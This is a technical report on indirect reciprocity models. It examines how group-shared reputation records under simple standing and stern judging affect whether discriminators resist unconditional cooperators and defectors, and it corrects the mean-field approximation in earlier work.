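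Whether z falls that far depends on where the cooperators stop spreading. Nakamura and Masuda's analysis covers only rare mutants, but the same reasoning gives an estimate. Only discriminators act on reputations, so as their share falls, a bad name does less harm and a refusal costs b(1 − θ)z. The two types earn the same when this equals c, at

z = c/[b(1 − θ)].

Unconditional cooperators earn more than discriminators when the share of discriminators is above this level and less when it is below, so the population settles at this mixture. For any θ above zero, the mixture contains more discriminators than the c/b needed to keep defectors out. With b = 3 and c = 1, the required share is 33 percent, and discriminators make up 83 percent of the mixture at θ = 0.6 and 42 percent at θ = 0.2. Unconditional cooperators therefore replace some discriminators without letting defectors invade, although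 the margin is small when most encounters are between groups.

Kessinger and colleagues found such mixtures in their model, with b = 2, c = 1, random mixing and both error rates at 2 percent. With five or more groups, discriminators who followed simple standing still kept out defectors, but unconditional cooperators invaded and formed a stable mixture with the discriminators. Nakamura and Masuda note that earlier models with private records often produced stable mixtures under variants of simple standing.

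Under image scoring, a mixture offers no such protection. Once the share of discriminators has fallen to c/[(1 − 2μ)b], the benefit of the reputation gained by helping equals the cost of helping, so all three types earn the same. Defectors can then gradually replace cooperators. Sasaki and colleagues describe how a population without groups drifts along a line of such mixtures until it reaches a point where defectors take over completely.

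Chance can also destroy the more stable mixtures that form under simple standing. *Tolerant indirect reciprocity can boost social welfare through solidarity with unconditional cooperators* (Okada, Sasaki and Nakai, 2017) simulated 100 players without groups. Each player kept a private record and saw 1 percent of all encounters. The benefit was three times the cost, and donors and observers each erred 3 percent of the time. Under simple standing, discriminators and unconditional cooperators usually coexisted. Cooperation survived if discriminators started at about 40 percent of the population or more, close to the one-third estimated above. When the benefit was large enough and mutations were rare, these mixed populations cooperated more than populations with a public record.

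Discriminators and unconditional cooperators earned nearly the same, so their shares fluctuated widely. Cooperation had collapsed after 100 generations in 23 of 100 runs that began with only discriminators, but it survived in all 100 runs with a public record.

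## When do unconditional defectors take over?

Unconditional defectors avoid the whole cost of helping but lose reputation. They take over if the saving is greater than the loss, which depends on how well observers can tell them from discriminators. Observers in every group can make this distinction under simple standing, but only the observer in the defector's own group can make it reliably under stern judging.

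### The defector's payoff

In Nakamura and Masuda's model, a rare unconditional defector earns

b·[θ·D_in + (1 − θ)·D_out],

where D_in and D_out are the chances that the defector has a good reputation in its own group and in another group. There is no cost term because a defector never helps. Write D for the bracket. Residents earn (b − c)s, where s is again the overall rate of help, so the defector's advantage is

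cs − b(s − D).

This has the same form as the advantage in a single group, with s and D in place of g and g_D. Discriminators keep defectors out if

b/c > s/(s − D).

A defector refuses everyone, so its reputation depends on what observers think of the people it refuses. Under both simple standing and stern judging, an observer who considers the recipient good with probability y judges the defector good with probability yμ + (1 − y)(1 − μ), or about 1 − y when the error rate μ is small. Defectors therefore benefit when many other people have bad reputations, because refusing those people looks justified.

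The averaged equations give the following figures for ten groups, b = 3, c = 1 and μ = 0.01:

| Rule | θ | Defector in good standing at home | Defector in good standing elsewhere | Resident's payoff | Defector's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple standing | 0.2 | 5% | 5% | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| Simple standing | 0.6 | 3% | 3% | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| Stern judging | 0.2 | 40% | 46% | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Stern judging | 0.6 | 21% | 48% | 1.6 | 1.0 |

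Under stern judging, other groups consider a discriminator good half the time, so outsiders hardly distinguish discriminators from defectors. At θ = 0.2, where four out of five encounters are with outsiders, a defector earns more than the resident discriminators.

### Simple standing

Under simple standing, nearly everyone in a population of discriminators has a good name in every record. A defector who refuses Ben therefore gets a bad name on the hill, by the harbour and anywhere else. It keeps a good name only if an observer makes an error or happens to have a bad entry for Ben, and both are rare. So s is close to 1, D is close to 0, and the defector's advantage is close to

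−(b − c).

This is negative whenever b exceeds c, regardless of θ and M, although both affect the small correction for errors. At μ = 0.01 and θ = 0.6, b/c must exceed 1.03, whether there are two groups or infinitely many. At θ = 0.2, it must exceed 1.04 with two groups and 1.06 with infinitely many. The threshold in a single group was 1.02, so dividing the record makes very little difference.

The result holds for any fixed θ above zero if errors are rare compared with θ, because about μ/θ of recipients have a bad entry in the donor's record. If θ is nearly as small as μ, bad entries are common and defectors can use them to disguise their defection.

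### Stern judging

Under stern judging, a discriminator's good conduct is rewarding mainly at home, since outsiders call discriminators good only half the time.

Suppose there are M villages, the hill record lists a recipient as good, and Carla refuses to help anyway. This is the only case in which a defector acts differently from a discriminator, since both refuse a recipient with a bad entry. Carla saves c. A good name is worth b, so what she loses depends on where the recipient lives:

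- If she refuses Ben, who lives on the hill, the hill observer disapproves. She will ask a neighbour for help with probability θ, so this costs her θb. Observers in other villages are as likely to consider Ben bad as good. They would have approved of help no more often than they approve of the refusal, so she loses nothing there on average.
- If she refuses Emil, who lives by the harbour, she again loses θb at home. The harbour observer almost certainly considers Emil good too, so she also loses b(1 − θ)/(M − 1) there. In any third village, helping and refusing are equally likely to earn approval.

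A discriminator helps nearly all insiders and half of all outsiders, so outsiders make up a share (1 − θ)/(1 + θ) of the people she helps. The average loss from refusing someone she would otherwise have helped is therefore

b·[θ + (1 − θ)²/((M − 1)(1 + θ))].

Discriminators are safe from defectors if this exceeds c. Rearranging gives Nakamura and Masuda's condition for rare errors:

b/c > (M − 1)(1 + θ)/[1 + (M − 3)θ + Mθ²].

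The lower limits on b/c are:

| Number of groups | θ = 0.2 | θ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.36 | 1.43 |
| 10 | 3.86 | 1.64 |
| Infinitely many | 5.00 | 1.67 |

As the number of groups grows, Carla becomes less and less likely to need help from Emil's village in particular. The second term in the bracket then disappears, leaving a loss of θb, and the condition tends to

b/c > 1/θ.

Masuda had found the same condition in a model in which people judge outsiders by the reputation of their group.

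Nakamura and Masuda say the limit is low if people mostly meet insiders or if there are few groups. With four or more groups, it falls steadily as θ rises, but with two groups it peaks at about 1.52 when θ is about 0.41, and it is lower at θ = 0.2 than at θ = 0.6. If there is only one other village and Carla deals mostly with its people, helping them improves her reputation among most of her future donors.

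With two groups and θ = 0.2, unconditional cooperators invade above 1.67, so discriminators are stable only if b/c lies between 1.36 and 1.67.

Kessinger and colleagues derived the condition again for donors who sometimes fail to help when they mean to, and found it consistent with Nakamura and Masuda's. They describe the population by the outgroup interaction rate ω, which is how often a possible encounter between groups takes place, relative to one within a group. The two measures are related by

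θ = 1/[1 + ω(M − 1)].

With ten groups, θ = 0.6 means that a possible encounter with an outsider is about 7 percent as likely to happen as one with an insider. Kessinger and colleagues consider values of ω up to 1, where mixing is random, so their results do not cover populations in which people prefer outsiders.

With random mixing, discriminators keep defectors out if their average reputation with each other is above a minimum, which is the same for simple standing and stern judging. At b/c = 2, with both kinds of error at 2 percent, discriminators must consider each other good at least 67 percent of the time. With two groups, the average is about 93 percent under simple standing and 72 percent under stern judging. Discriminators therefore keep defectors out under both norms, but under stern judging, slightly more disagreement could bring the average below the minimum.

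### A more selective defector

Under stern judging, a player who refuses all her neighbours but treats outsiders according to their reputations is a stronger challenger than an unconditional defector. Carla loses less by refusing Ben than by refusing Emil, because outsiders have no reliable opinion of Ben. Each time she refuses a neighbour, she saves c and loses θb, so she gains whenever b/c is below 1/θ, however many groups there are.

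With two groups, θ = 0.2, b = 1.5 and c = 1, b/c lies inside the narrow stable range of 1.36 to 1.67. When errors are rare, a resident earns 0.30 and an unconditional defector earns 0.24, but a mutant that refuses help only to insiders earns 0.44. Keeping out this mutant would require b/c to exceed 5, but unconditional cooperators invade above 1.67. Residents in the stable range therefore resist only the two mutants that Nakamura and Masuda tested, unconditional cooperators and unconditional defectors.

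With many groups, the selective defector makes little difference, because unconditional defectors already invade at nearly the same b/c. The selective defector also gains nothing under simple standing when errors are rare. In that case, outsiders know that Ben is good, so if Carla refuses to help him, she loses her good reputation with everyone, and she loses b to save c.

### After defectors invade

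Defectors who invade under stern judging keep spreading because only discriminators reward a good reputation. With each discriminator who disappears, a good reputation brings less benefit and defection becomes more advantageous. Under simple standing, by contrast, invading unconditional cooperators stop spreading when they reach a stable mixture with discriminators.

The calculation is simple when there are infinitely many groups and errors are rare. Let z be the share of discriminators in a population that otherwise consists of defectors. Outsiders then call everyone good half the time, whatever their type. Only the home record distinguishes the two types, and only a share z of neighbours acts on it. Refusing someone with a good entry therefore costs θbz and saves c, so discriminators do better than defectors only if

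z > c/(θb).

With b = 3, c = 1 and θ = 0.6, discriminators drive out the defectors if they start above 56 percent of the population and disappear if they start below it. In a single group with rare errors, the threshold would be one third. At θ = 0.2, the formula gives a threshold of 167 percent, so even a population made up entirely of discriminators cannot resist the first defectors. Once defectors have taken over, nobody helps and every payoff is zero.

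Defectors are thus more dangerous than unconditional cooperators, because they end cooperation altogether and selection for them can be strong. In the table for ten groups and θ = 0.2, a defector under stern judging earns about 12 percent more than a resident, and this advantage grows as defectors spread. The unconditional cooperator's advantage under simple standing was less than 4 percent at the same θ, b and c.

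### Which rule is stable over a wider range?

On a chart with θ from 0 to 1 on the horizontal axis and b/c from 1 upward on the vertical axis, the curve for simple standing rises from 1 at θ = 0 to 2 at θ = 1/2, then grows without limit as θ approaches 1. Discriminators are stable below this curve, and unconditional cooperators invade above it. The curve for stern judging with infinitely many groups is the mirror image, falling through 2 at θ = 1/2 to 1 at θ = 1. Discriminators are stable above this curve, and defectors invade below it.

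The curves cross at θ = 1/2 and b/c = 2, dividing the chart into four areas. With ten groups the picture is nearly the same, and one point from each area shows what happens:

| θ | b/c | Simple standing | Stern judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.5 | Stable | Defectors invade |
| 0.6 | 2 | Stable | Stable |
| 0.6 | 3 | Cooperators invade | Stable |
| 0.2 | 3 | Cooperators invade | Defectors invade |

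Simple standing is therefore the safer rule when helping brings a modest benefit, and stern judging is safer when the benefit is large. If people mostly deal with outsiders, neither rule protects discriminators over a wide range of b/c. With two groups and θ = 0.2, the stable ranges, unusually, do not overlap. Simple standing protects discriminators when b/c is between 1 and 1.25, and stern judging does so when b/c is between 1.36 and 1.67.

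Nakamura and Masuda conclude that the stable region is larger under stern judging than under simple standing. Neither region contains the other, so which is larger depends on the scale used. When measured along b/c, the region for stern judging is larger because it has no upper limit when θ is at least 1/M, while the region for simple standing always has one.

The ratio c/b contains the same information as b/c but always lies between 0 and 1. For a given θ, simple standing is stable when c/b is between 1 − θ and 1, and stern judging with infinitely many groups is stable when c/b is between 0 and θ. Both ranges have length θ, so each rule is stable in exactly half of a chart that plots θ against c/b. With two or ten groups, stern judging is stable in about 52 percent of the chart, but this small advantage disappears if the mutants also include selective defectors. Stern judging thus tolerates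 much larger benefits, but it is not generally stable under more conditions. Where both rules are stable, discriminators help each other more often under simple standing.

### Mixing the two rules

Since each rule is weak against a different mutant, observers might do better with the mixed rule, judging sternly with probability α. Nakamura and Masuda computed its limits for two groups and for infinitely many, with θ at 0.2 and at 0.6. In all four cases, both limits on b/c rose with α. At μ = 0.01, the equations give these stable ranges of b/c for two of the cases:

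| Chance of judging sternly (α) | Two groups, θ = 0.6 | Infinitely many groups, θ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.03 to 2.6 | 1.06 to 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.04 to 11.6 | 1.5 to 2.7 |
| 0.9 | above 1.14 | above 3.4 |
| 1 | above 1.46 | above 5.1 |

The limits at α = 1 are slightly higher than those from the formula for stern judging because the formula ignores errors.

The lower limit rises because stern verdicts spread disagreement. More discriminators get a bad reputation among outsiders, so they gain less from good conduct, and defectors can refuse more people without blame. With two groups and θ = 0.6, this effect is weak until observers are stern nearly all the time, because an occasional lenient verdict stops most disagreements from spreading. With infinitely many groups and θ = 0.2, most encounters are between people who read different records, and the lower limit is already 1.5 when observers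 are stern half the time.

The upper limit rises because a stern observer punishes people who help a bad recipient. Take two villages, rare errors and a recipient whom only the hill record lists as bad. If Carla helps him instead of refusing, she gains b(1 − θ) by the harbour, as she would under simple standing. At home, the observer judges her sternly with probability α, which costs her αθb on average. Helping therefore pays only if b[1 − (1 + α)θ] exceeds c, and discriminators keep unconditional cooperators out as long as

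b/c < 1/[1 − (1 + α)θ].

This gives the limit for simple standing at α = 0 and the limit for stern judging with two groups at α = 1. At θ = 0.6, the bracket reaches zero when α = 2/3, and for larger α no benefit is large enough for cooperators to invade.

A larger θ widens the stable range under mixed rules, and having fewer groups also widens it when θ is large, because disagreements with other groups then matter less. With two groups and θ = 0.6, a mixed rule can do better than either pure one. If observers judge sternly 70 percent of the time, discriminators resist both unconditional cooperators and unconditional defectors at any b/c above about 1.06, and they still help 91 percent of outsiders, compared with only half under pure stern judging.

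## Do simulations bear out the averaged equations?

The limits on b/c for unconditional cooperators and defectors all come from averaged equations. Nakamura and Masuda compared the rates of help that these equations predict with simulations and found a good match. But their simulations contained no mutants, so these did not test the limits. The limit for cooperators under simple standing is too low when there are more than two groups, while the limits for stern judging are correct.

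### Two opinions about one person

To calculate how often Carla from the hill gets a bad name at the harbour for refusing someone, we need the joint probability that the hill record lists a recipient as bad and the harbour record lists the same recipient as good.

Nakamura and Masuda begin with equations that contain these joint probabilities. They then replace each one with a product of averages. If the recipient comes from the donor's own group, for example, the chance of a bad entry in the donor's record and a good one in the observer's becomes

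(1 − g_in)·g_out.

If the recipient comes from a third group, it becomes (1 − g_out)·g_out. This step is the mean-field approximation.

The equation for g_in does not need this step, because the donor and the observer at home read the same entry. The other equation does, and the step is questionable because all M observers watch the same act. If Carla refuses a man whom four other villages consider good, all four record her as bad at once. Someone with a bad entry in one of those records is much more likely than average to have a bad entry in the others.

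Uchida and Sasaki consider the product valid when only a very small fraction of the population sees each act, but Nakamura and Masuda's observers see every act.

How much this matters depends on the reputation rule. Under image scoring, two observers judge the same act the same way unless one of them errs, so at μ = 0.01 they agree about a person 98 percent of the time. If their opinions were independent, they would agree only half the time, because half the population is bad on average. The product is badly wrong here, but the error doesn't matter because observers who use image scoring ignore the recipient's reputation.

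### What the 2012 simulations tested

Nakamura and Masuda simulated 1,000 discriminators in either two groups of 500 or ten groups of 100. At the start, every entry in every record was "unknown". Donors helped unknown recipients, and observers judged such encounters by image scoring. Each run lasted 100,000 rounds, so each person was the donor 100 times on average. The assessment error was μ = 0.01.

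The paper calculates overall cooperation and ingroup bias by counting the good entries in each group's record at the end of a run, both for the group's own members and for outsiders. It averages the results over 100 runs and repeats the procedure for different values of θ under simple standing and stern judging. It describes the formulas and the simulations as "sufficiently close".

These runs test the approximation, because the program stored every entry separately and did not assume that opinions were independent. But they test it only for the residents' reputations, since everyone was a discriminator and nobody reproduced or changed strategy. Nakamura and Masuda used the averaged equations to calculate the two mutants' payoffs and the stable ranges under mixed rules.

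A close match on a chart can also hide an error that matters for stability. Under simple standing nearly everyone is good, so two methods can differ substantially on the few bad entries and still give almost the same rate of cooperation.

### Following one mistake through the records

The following calculation gives the number of bad entries under simple standing without assuming independence. It is original to this report and does not come from Nakamura and Masuda. It tracks which groups list a person as bad and is accurate to first order in μ, so it ignores combinations of two or more errors.

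Under simple standing, apart from new errors, a donor who helps is good in every record, and a donor who refuses is bad in exactly the records where the recipient was good.

Suppose there are five villages: the hill, the harbour, the mill, the forest and the moor. The observer in the hill village lists Ben as bad by mistake.

| Event | Who now has bad entries | Where |
|---|---|---|
| The hill observer misjudges Ben | Ben | Hill |
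| Carla from the hill refuses Ben | Carla | Harbour, mill, forest, moor |
| Emil from the harbour refuses Carla | Emil | Hill |
| Another hill villager refuses Emil | That villager | Harbour, mill, forest, moor |

The averaged equations get the third event wrong. The mill, the forest and the moor all saw Carla refuse Ben, as the harbour did, so they approve of Emil's refusal, and only the hill holds it against him. The equations treat the mill's opinion of Carla as independent of the harbour's. Since nearly everyone is good on average, the equations assume that the mill almost certainly considers her good, and they predict that Emil will get a bad name at the mill, in the forest and on the moor as well as on the hill.

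The chain can then continue only if the next person Emil asks for help comes from the hill. With many villages, that is unlikely.

To turn this into numbers, let x be the chance that one particular outside group, and no other group, lists a person as bad. Let y be the chance that every group except the person's own does so. For three or more groups,

x = μ + [(1 − θ)/(M − 1)]·y

y = θμ + (1 − θ)·x.

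In the first equation, the outside observer either made an error (μ) or disapproved when the person refused a member of the observer's own group whom everyone else considered bad, as happened to Emil. In the second equation, the person, like Carla, refused someone whom only the home record listed as bad. That recipient was a neighbour with probability θμ or an outsider with probability (1 − θ)x.

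An outside group lists the person as bad in both cases, so the share of bad entries is x + y. Solving the equations gives

1 − g_out ≈ μ·[1 + (M − θ)/(M − 1 − (1 − θ)²)].

With two groups, this reduces to μ(1 + θ)/θ, the same as the averaged result. Because there is only one other group, a person who is bad in one record is almost always good in the other, so the two opinions differ as often as the product of averages predicts, to first order in μ.

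With infinitely many groups, the share of bad entries is 2μ, whatever θ is. One μ comes from errors about the person. The other comes from people like Carla, who refused someone because of an isolated error in their own group's record. For μ = 0.01, the shares of bad entries in another group's record are:

| θ | Two groups | Three groups | Ten groups | Infinitely many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6.0% | 3.1% | 2.2% | 2.0% |
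| 0.6 | 2.7% | 2.3% | 2.1% | 2.0% |

The formula μ(1 + θ)/θ gives the figures in the two-group column for any number of groups. With ten groups and θ = 0.6, it overstates the share of bad entries by about 0.6 points. Overall help is 98.6 percent, compared with 98.3 from the formula, and ingroup bias is 1.1 points, compared with 1.7.

Nakamura and Masuda plotted these biases on the same axes as the biases under stern judging, which are close to 49 points, so a discrepancy of half a point would hardly show. At θ = 0.2 the discrepancy is larger, about 3 points in overall help and nearly 4 in bias.

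### The corrected limit for unconditional cooperators

Carla lost her good name in the other villages when she refused Ben, but Emil lost almost nothing when he refused Carla. The averaged equations assume that both refusals harm the person who refuses, so they overstate the advantage of never refusing anyone.

With very many groups, a discriminator refuses an insider with probability θμ and an outsider with probability 2(1 − θ)μ, which adds up to (2 − θ)μ. Each refusal saves c. But only a refusal based on an isolated error in the home record damages the donor's standing elsewhere, and such refusals happen with probability μ. Each of them costs b(1 − θ). Discriminators therefore keep unconditional cooperators out if (2 − θ)c exceeds (1 − θ)b, or

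b/c < 1 + 1/(1 − θ).

The averaged equations gave a limit of 1/(1 − θ), so the correction raises it by 1. At θ = 0.6, discriminators resist cooperators up to b/c = 3.5 instead of 2.5.

The limit for any number of groups follows from the payoffs. The unconditional cooperator's payoff, b(1 − μ) − c, needs no correction. Let L be the share of recipients whom residents refuse:

L = θμ + (1 − θ)(1 − g_out).

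Residents earn (b − c)(1 − L), so they do better than the cooperator if b/c is below L/(L − μ). Inserting the corrected g_out gives

b/c < (M − 1)(2 − θ)/[(1 − θ)(M − θ)].

The upper limits on b/c under simple standing are therefore:

| θ | Two groups | Three groups | Ten groups | Infinitely many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 1.61 | 2.07 | 2.25 |
| 0.6 | 2.50 | 2.92 | 3.35 | 3.50 |
| 0.9 | 10.0 | 10.5 | 10.9 | 11.0 |

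Here too, the averaged equations give the values in the two-group column for any number of groups. Under simple standing, however, having more groups makes discriminators safer from unconditional cooperators. To resist them at b/c = 3, discriminators need two-thirds of encounters to take place within groups if there are two groups, but only 54 percent if there are ten and 51 percent if there are fifty.

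### Why such a small error matters

The correction raises a resident's payoff only slightly, from 1.967 to 1.9715 with ten groups, θ = 0.6, b = 3, c = 1 and μ = 0.01. But an unconditional cooperator earns 1.970, so it does better than a resident by about 0.003 under the averaged equations and worse by about 0.0015 under the corrected ones.

The mistake in the averaged equations is proportional to μ, but so is the whole difference in payoff between the two types. Making errors rarer therefore shrinks both by the same factor and leaves the incorrect limit on b/c unchanged.

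Under simple standing, the payoff difference between discriminators and defectors is roughly b − c, so an error of order μ cannot change which of them does better. The lower limit on b/c therefore remains close to 1.

For ten groups, the correction reverses one of the four results in the earlier comparison of simple standing and stern judging. At θ = 0.6 and b/c = 3, discriminators are stable under both rules, whereas in the averaged equations cooperators invade under simple standing. At θ = 0.2 and b/c = 3, cooperators still invade.

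It also changes which rule is stable over a wider range. Nakamura and Masuda concluded that stern judging has the larger stable region. On a chart that plots θ against c/b, with rare errors, the stable shares are:

| Number of groups | Simple standing | Stern judging |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 52% |
| 3 | 60% | 55% |
| 10 | 67% | 52% |
| Infinitely many | 69% | 50% |

On this scale, simple standing has the larger region when there are three or more groups, but stern judging's is still larger if the regions are measured along b/c.

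The stable ranges for mixed rules with infinitely many groups need a similar correction because they came from the same equations. At θ = 0.2, for example, the upper limit for pure simple standing is about 2.25 rather than 1.3.

### Donors who fail to help

Nakamura and Masuda ran a second set of simulations, with ten groups, in which donors who meant to help failed with probability 0.01 or 0.1. Cooperation and ingroup bias both fell under simple standing and stern judging, and Nakamura and Masuda considered the results otherwise similar to those without such failures. They compared these runs only with the formulas for donors who never fail.

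The comparison is more informative if the averaged equations also include the failures. Under simple standing with θ = 0.6, μ = 0.01 and a failure rate of 0.1, the equations then predict that about 90 percent of insiders and 81 percent of outsiders have a good reputation. Failures would therefore raise ingroup bias from less than 2 percentage points to about 9, but in the simulations ingroup bias fell.

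The reason is again that everyone watches the same act. If Ana sets out to repair a roof and never gets there, observers in all ten villages give her a bad reputation. When the next person she asks refuses to help, observers in all ten approve, because they all regard her as bad. The averaged equations, however, assume that Ana probably has a good reputation in each of the other villages, so they predict that the person who refused her gets a bad reputation in most of them.

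If we keep track of which groups list a person as bad, as before, we get a bias of about 1 point with or without failures. Nakamura and Masuda's simulations fit this far better than a rise to 9 points. The simulations therefore provide some evidence against the averaged equations for simple standing, although Nakamura and Masuda did not use them for that purpose.

Under stern judging, the averaged equations do predict the fall in bias, from 49 to about 42 points, because failures lower people's standing in their own group but leave their standing in other groups near one half.

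### Why the limits for stern judging survive

Under stern judging, two observers agree about a donor exactly when they agree about the recipient, unless one of them errs. This holds whatever the donor does, so the donor's own opinion of the recipient doesn't affect whether the observers agree about the donor.

This makes it possible to calculate agreement exactly, without the mean-field approximation. Each time reputations are renewed, independent errors by the two observers multiply the excess of agreement over one half by (1 − 2μ)². Nothing restores this excess, so in the long run any two observers agree about a person exactly half the time. An outside observer approves of a donor when the observer's entry for the recipient matches the one the donor read, so g_out is exactly 1/2 for any θ and M.

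Uchida and Sasaki found the same cancellation in a population without groups. Their equation for the average reputation contained the joint opinions of two people, and the equation for those joint opinions contained the joint opinions of three. The three-person terms cancelled, so they could solve the remaining system.

The calculation also shows that Nakamura and Masuda ran their simulations long enough for reputations to come within about a percentage point of their final values. At μ = 0.01, the excess falls by about 4 percent per act. After 100 acts per person, roughly 2 percent of the initial excess is left, so two observers who agreed completely at first now agree about 51 percent of the time.

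The mutants' payoffs do not depend on joint opinions either. Neither mutant consults a record, so knowing how often an observer considers recipients good is enough to predict that observer's verdict on either of them. Since g_in and g_out are exact, the payoffs of the residents and both mutants are exact too. Nakamura and Masuda's conditions for keeping out cooperators and defectors under stern judging therefore hold as stated, for rare errors and a very large population.

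The selective defector does act on the home record when it meets outsiders, so its payoff depends on how often other observers agree with that record. They agree exactly half the time, as the averaged equations assume, so this mutant's payoff is also correct.

### Other evidence that opinions are correlated

Krellner and Han (2023), in *We both think you did wrong*, measured agreement directly. They simulated populations of 100 people who each kept a private record, and compared 171 combinations of judging and helping rules at 15 combinations of error rates. If r is the average share of good opinions, two people with independent opinions would agree about a third person with probability

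r² + (1 − r)².

When everyone saw every act, agreement among conditional cooperators was at least 5 percentage points above the formula's value in 25.2 percent of cases. In some of these cases, agreement was nearly complete although the formula gave one half. Populations of unconditional cooperators or defectors showed almost no extra agreement.

Krellner and Han attribute the difference to luck. Two conditional cooperators with the same strategy may meet different recipients, so that one helps and the other refuses. All observers see the same two acts, so the first donor may end up with a good reputation almost everywhere and the second with a bad one. Players of the same unconditional type always act alike, so their reputations do not diverge in this way.

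Agreement fell steadily as fewer people saw each act. With a single observer per act, it almost exactly matched the value for independent opinions. This supports Uchida and Sasaki's condition for using a product of averages. Nakamura and Masuda's model is at the opposite extreme.

Krellner and Han also built a model that tracks both average reputation and agreement. When everyone saw every act, its predictions of conditional cooperators' average reputation were noticeably better in 24 percent of cases than those of a model based on averages alone. The largest improvement across all types was about 50 percentage points. They did not simulate separate groups, but they suggest an extension in which a few observers share their verdicts with many others, which resembles Nakamura and Masuda's model. They expect this to produce even more agreement.

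Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2022), in *Reputation structure in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment*, calculated how many people consider each member of a population good. Under simple standing, most members have a good name with nearly everyone, and a small minority have a bad name with nearly everyone. With an assessment error of 1 percent and no failures to help, their formulas give:

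| Share of the population | Considered good by |
|---|---|
| 98% | 99% of people |
| 1% | 97% of people |
| 1% | 2% of people |

The last row contains people like Carla, who refused to help someone whom nearly everyone else considered good. The middle row contains people like Emil, who refused to help someone in the last row and lost hardly any standing. Across all three rows, an average of about 2 percent of opinions are bad, or 2μ. If opinions were independent, the averaged equation for very many groups and θ = 0 would give about 9 percent. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki found that under stern judging, about half the population considers each person good, whatever the error rates.

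The corrected limit on b/c also has independent support in one case. Setting θ = 0 with infinitely many groups amounts to fully private assessment. The corrected formula then gives b/c < 2, whereas the averaged one gives b/c < 1, which leaves no stable range. In their study of the leading eight, Fujimoto and Ohtsuki derived the limit of 2 for unconditional cooperators under simple standing, also to first order in the error rate. Their method for calculating the distribution of opinions does not assume independence.

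Unlike Nakamura and Masuda, they also simulated mutants. In populations of 10,000, they made 3 percent of the members unconditional cooperators or defectors and measured how much help residents and mutants received. Nobody appears to have done the same for populations divided into groups, so only the calculation supports the corrected limit for θ between 0 and 1.

The limit of 2 is consistent with Fujimoto and Ohtsuki's finding that simple standing was stable at b/c = 3 when mutants could use other reputation rules, because the mutant that considers everyone good also makes assessment errors. It occasionally refuses to help people by mistake and loses its good reputation, which never happens to a true unconditional cooperator. It therefore needs a larger benefit to invade.

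The correction does not necessarily apply to the model of Kessinger and colleagues, in which two groups usually judge a person by different acts toward different recipients. A refusal seen by one group does not give the donor a bad reputation in every group at once, so treating the groups' opinions as independent is much more reasonable there.

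## Can discriminators survive when everyone judges alone?

When everyone keeps a private record of everyone's reputation, each person is in effect a group of one. There are then as many groups as people, and θ is 0 because nobody ever meets an insider. The result is the same with larger groups if there are very many of them and members of the same group almost never deal with each other. Carla may share the hill record with a hundred neighbours, but if she never helps them or asks them for help, it makes no difference to her that they read the same entries.

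Nakamura and Masuda applied their stability conditions to the limit where everyone judges alone and concluded that discriminators are unstable under both simple standing and stern judging. Under simple standing, stability requires b/c to lie between 1 and 1/(1 − θ), and this range vanishes as θ falls to 0. Under stern judging with infinitely many groups, stability requires b/c to exceed 1/θ, which grows without bound as θ falls to 0. They considered these results consistent with earlier numerical studies of private reputations.

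In 2023, Fujimoto and Ohtsuki confirmed the conclusion for stern judging but found that simple standing can be stable when everyone judges alone. The results differ because Nakamura and Masuda treated opinions as independent and because the two studies tested different mutants.

### Why independent opinions rule out stability

In this limit, the averaged equations could not have given any other answer. They treat a donor's opinion of a recipient as unrelated to anyone else's, so to the people watching, a discriminator seems to decide by tossing a weighted coin. If a share g of recipients have a good entry in her record, she helps with probability g, and her refusals fall on people with good and bad names alike. She therefore behaves like an unconditional cooperator with probability g and like an unconditional defector the rest of the time, and earns

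g × (cooperator's payoff) + (1 − g) × (defector's payoff).

The discriminator's payoff is an average of the two mutants' payoffs, so at least one mutant does as well as the discriminator or better, whatever the error rate and the benefit. This holds for all four reputation rules because none of them depends on the donor's previous reputation.

In the averaged equations for simple standing with a 1 percent error rate, defectors invade when b/c is below 1.12, and unconditional cooperators invade when it is above 1.12. At exactly 1.12, all three types earn the same.

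Discriminators can beat both unconditional cooperators and defectors only if the people they refuse to help are also bad in others' eyes more often than expected by chance. This depends on how closely separate observers' opinions agree.

### Tracking how many people think well of someone

In 2022, Fujimoto and Ohtsuki worked out how to calculate this agreement. In their model, each person has a goodness p, the share of the population who consider that person good. Everyone watches every act and updates a private record, and each observer errs independently with probability μ.

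Suppose someone with goodness p asks Ana for help. Ana could be anybody, so the chance that she thinks well of this person, and therefore helps, is p. Under simple standing, her own goodness then changes as follows:

- If Ana helps, everyone approves except the observers who err. Her goodness becomes 1 − μ, whatever p was.
- If Ana refuses, the people who thought well of the recipient disapprove, and the others approve. Allowing for errors, her goodness becomes pμ + (1 − p)(1 − μ).

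A person's goodness thus depends only on their latest act and on the recipient's goodness at the time. To find every value that can occur, one starts from 1 − μ and applies the formula for refusals again and again. The chance of each refusal then gives the share of people at each value. With an assessment error of 10 percent and donors who never fail to help, the result is:

| Latest act as donor | Considered good by | Share of population |
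|---|---|---|
| Helped someone | 90% | 81.5% |
| Refused someone in the first row | 18% | 8.2% |
| Refused someone in the second row | 76% | 6.7% |
| Refused someone in the third row | 30% | 1.6% |
| Refused someone further down | 37% to 66% | 2.0% |

The first row also gives the overall rate of help, since it contains everyone whose latest act was to help. In a finite population, each value spreads into a narrow bell curve. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki found that such curves closely matched simulations of 500 people, averaged over 1,000 snapshots.

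Under stern judging, a donor who helps a recipient with goodness p ends up with goodness p(1 − μ) + (1 − p)μ, and one who refuses ends up with pμ + (1 − p)(1 − μ). Either way, the donor's goodness is 1 − 2μ times as far from 1/2 as the recipient's was. After enough acts, about half the population therefore considers each person good. With 500 people, chance typically moves an individual's goodness only about two percentage points from 1/2.

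Simple standing therefore produces a much higher average reputation, but the people in the second row of the table have a worse reputation than anyone does under stern judging. Most observers agree that these people are bad, and the averaged equations do not account for this agreement.

### Sixteen rules against each other

In their 2023 study, Fujimoto and Ohtsuki let mutants have their own reputation rule. An observer can face four situations, since the donor either helps or refuses and the observer considers the recipient either good or bad. A rule judges the donor good or bad in each situation, so there are 2⁴ = 16 rules. Residents and mutants all help the people they themselves consider good, so they differ only in how they judge.

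Fujimoto and Ohtsuki tested every rule as a resident against every other rule as a rare mutant. Residents and mutants judge the same act differently, so each person now has two values, their goodness among residents and their goodness among mutants. They used the joint distribution of these values to calculate how often each type gives and receives help, and hence which type earns more.

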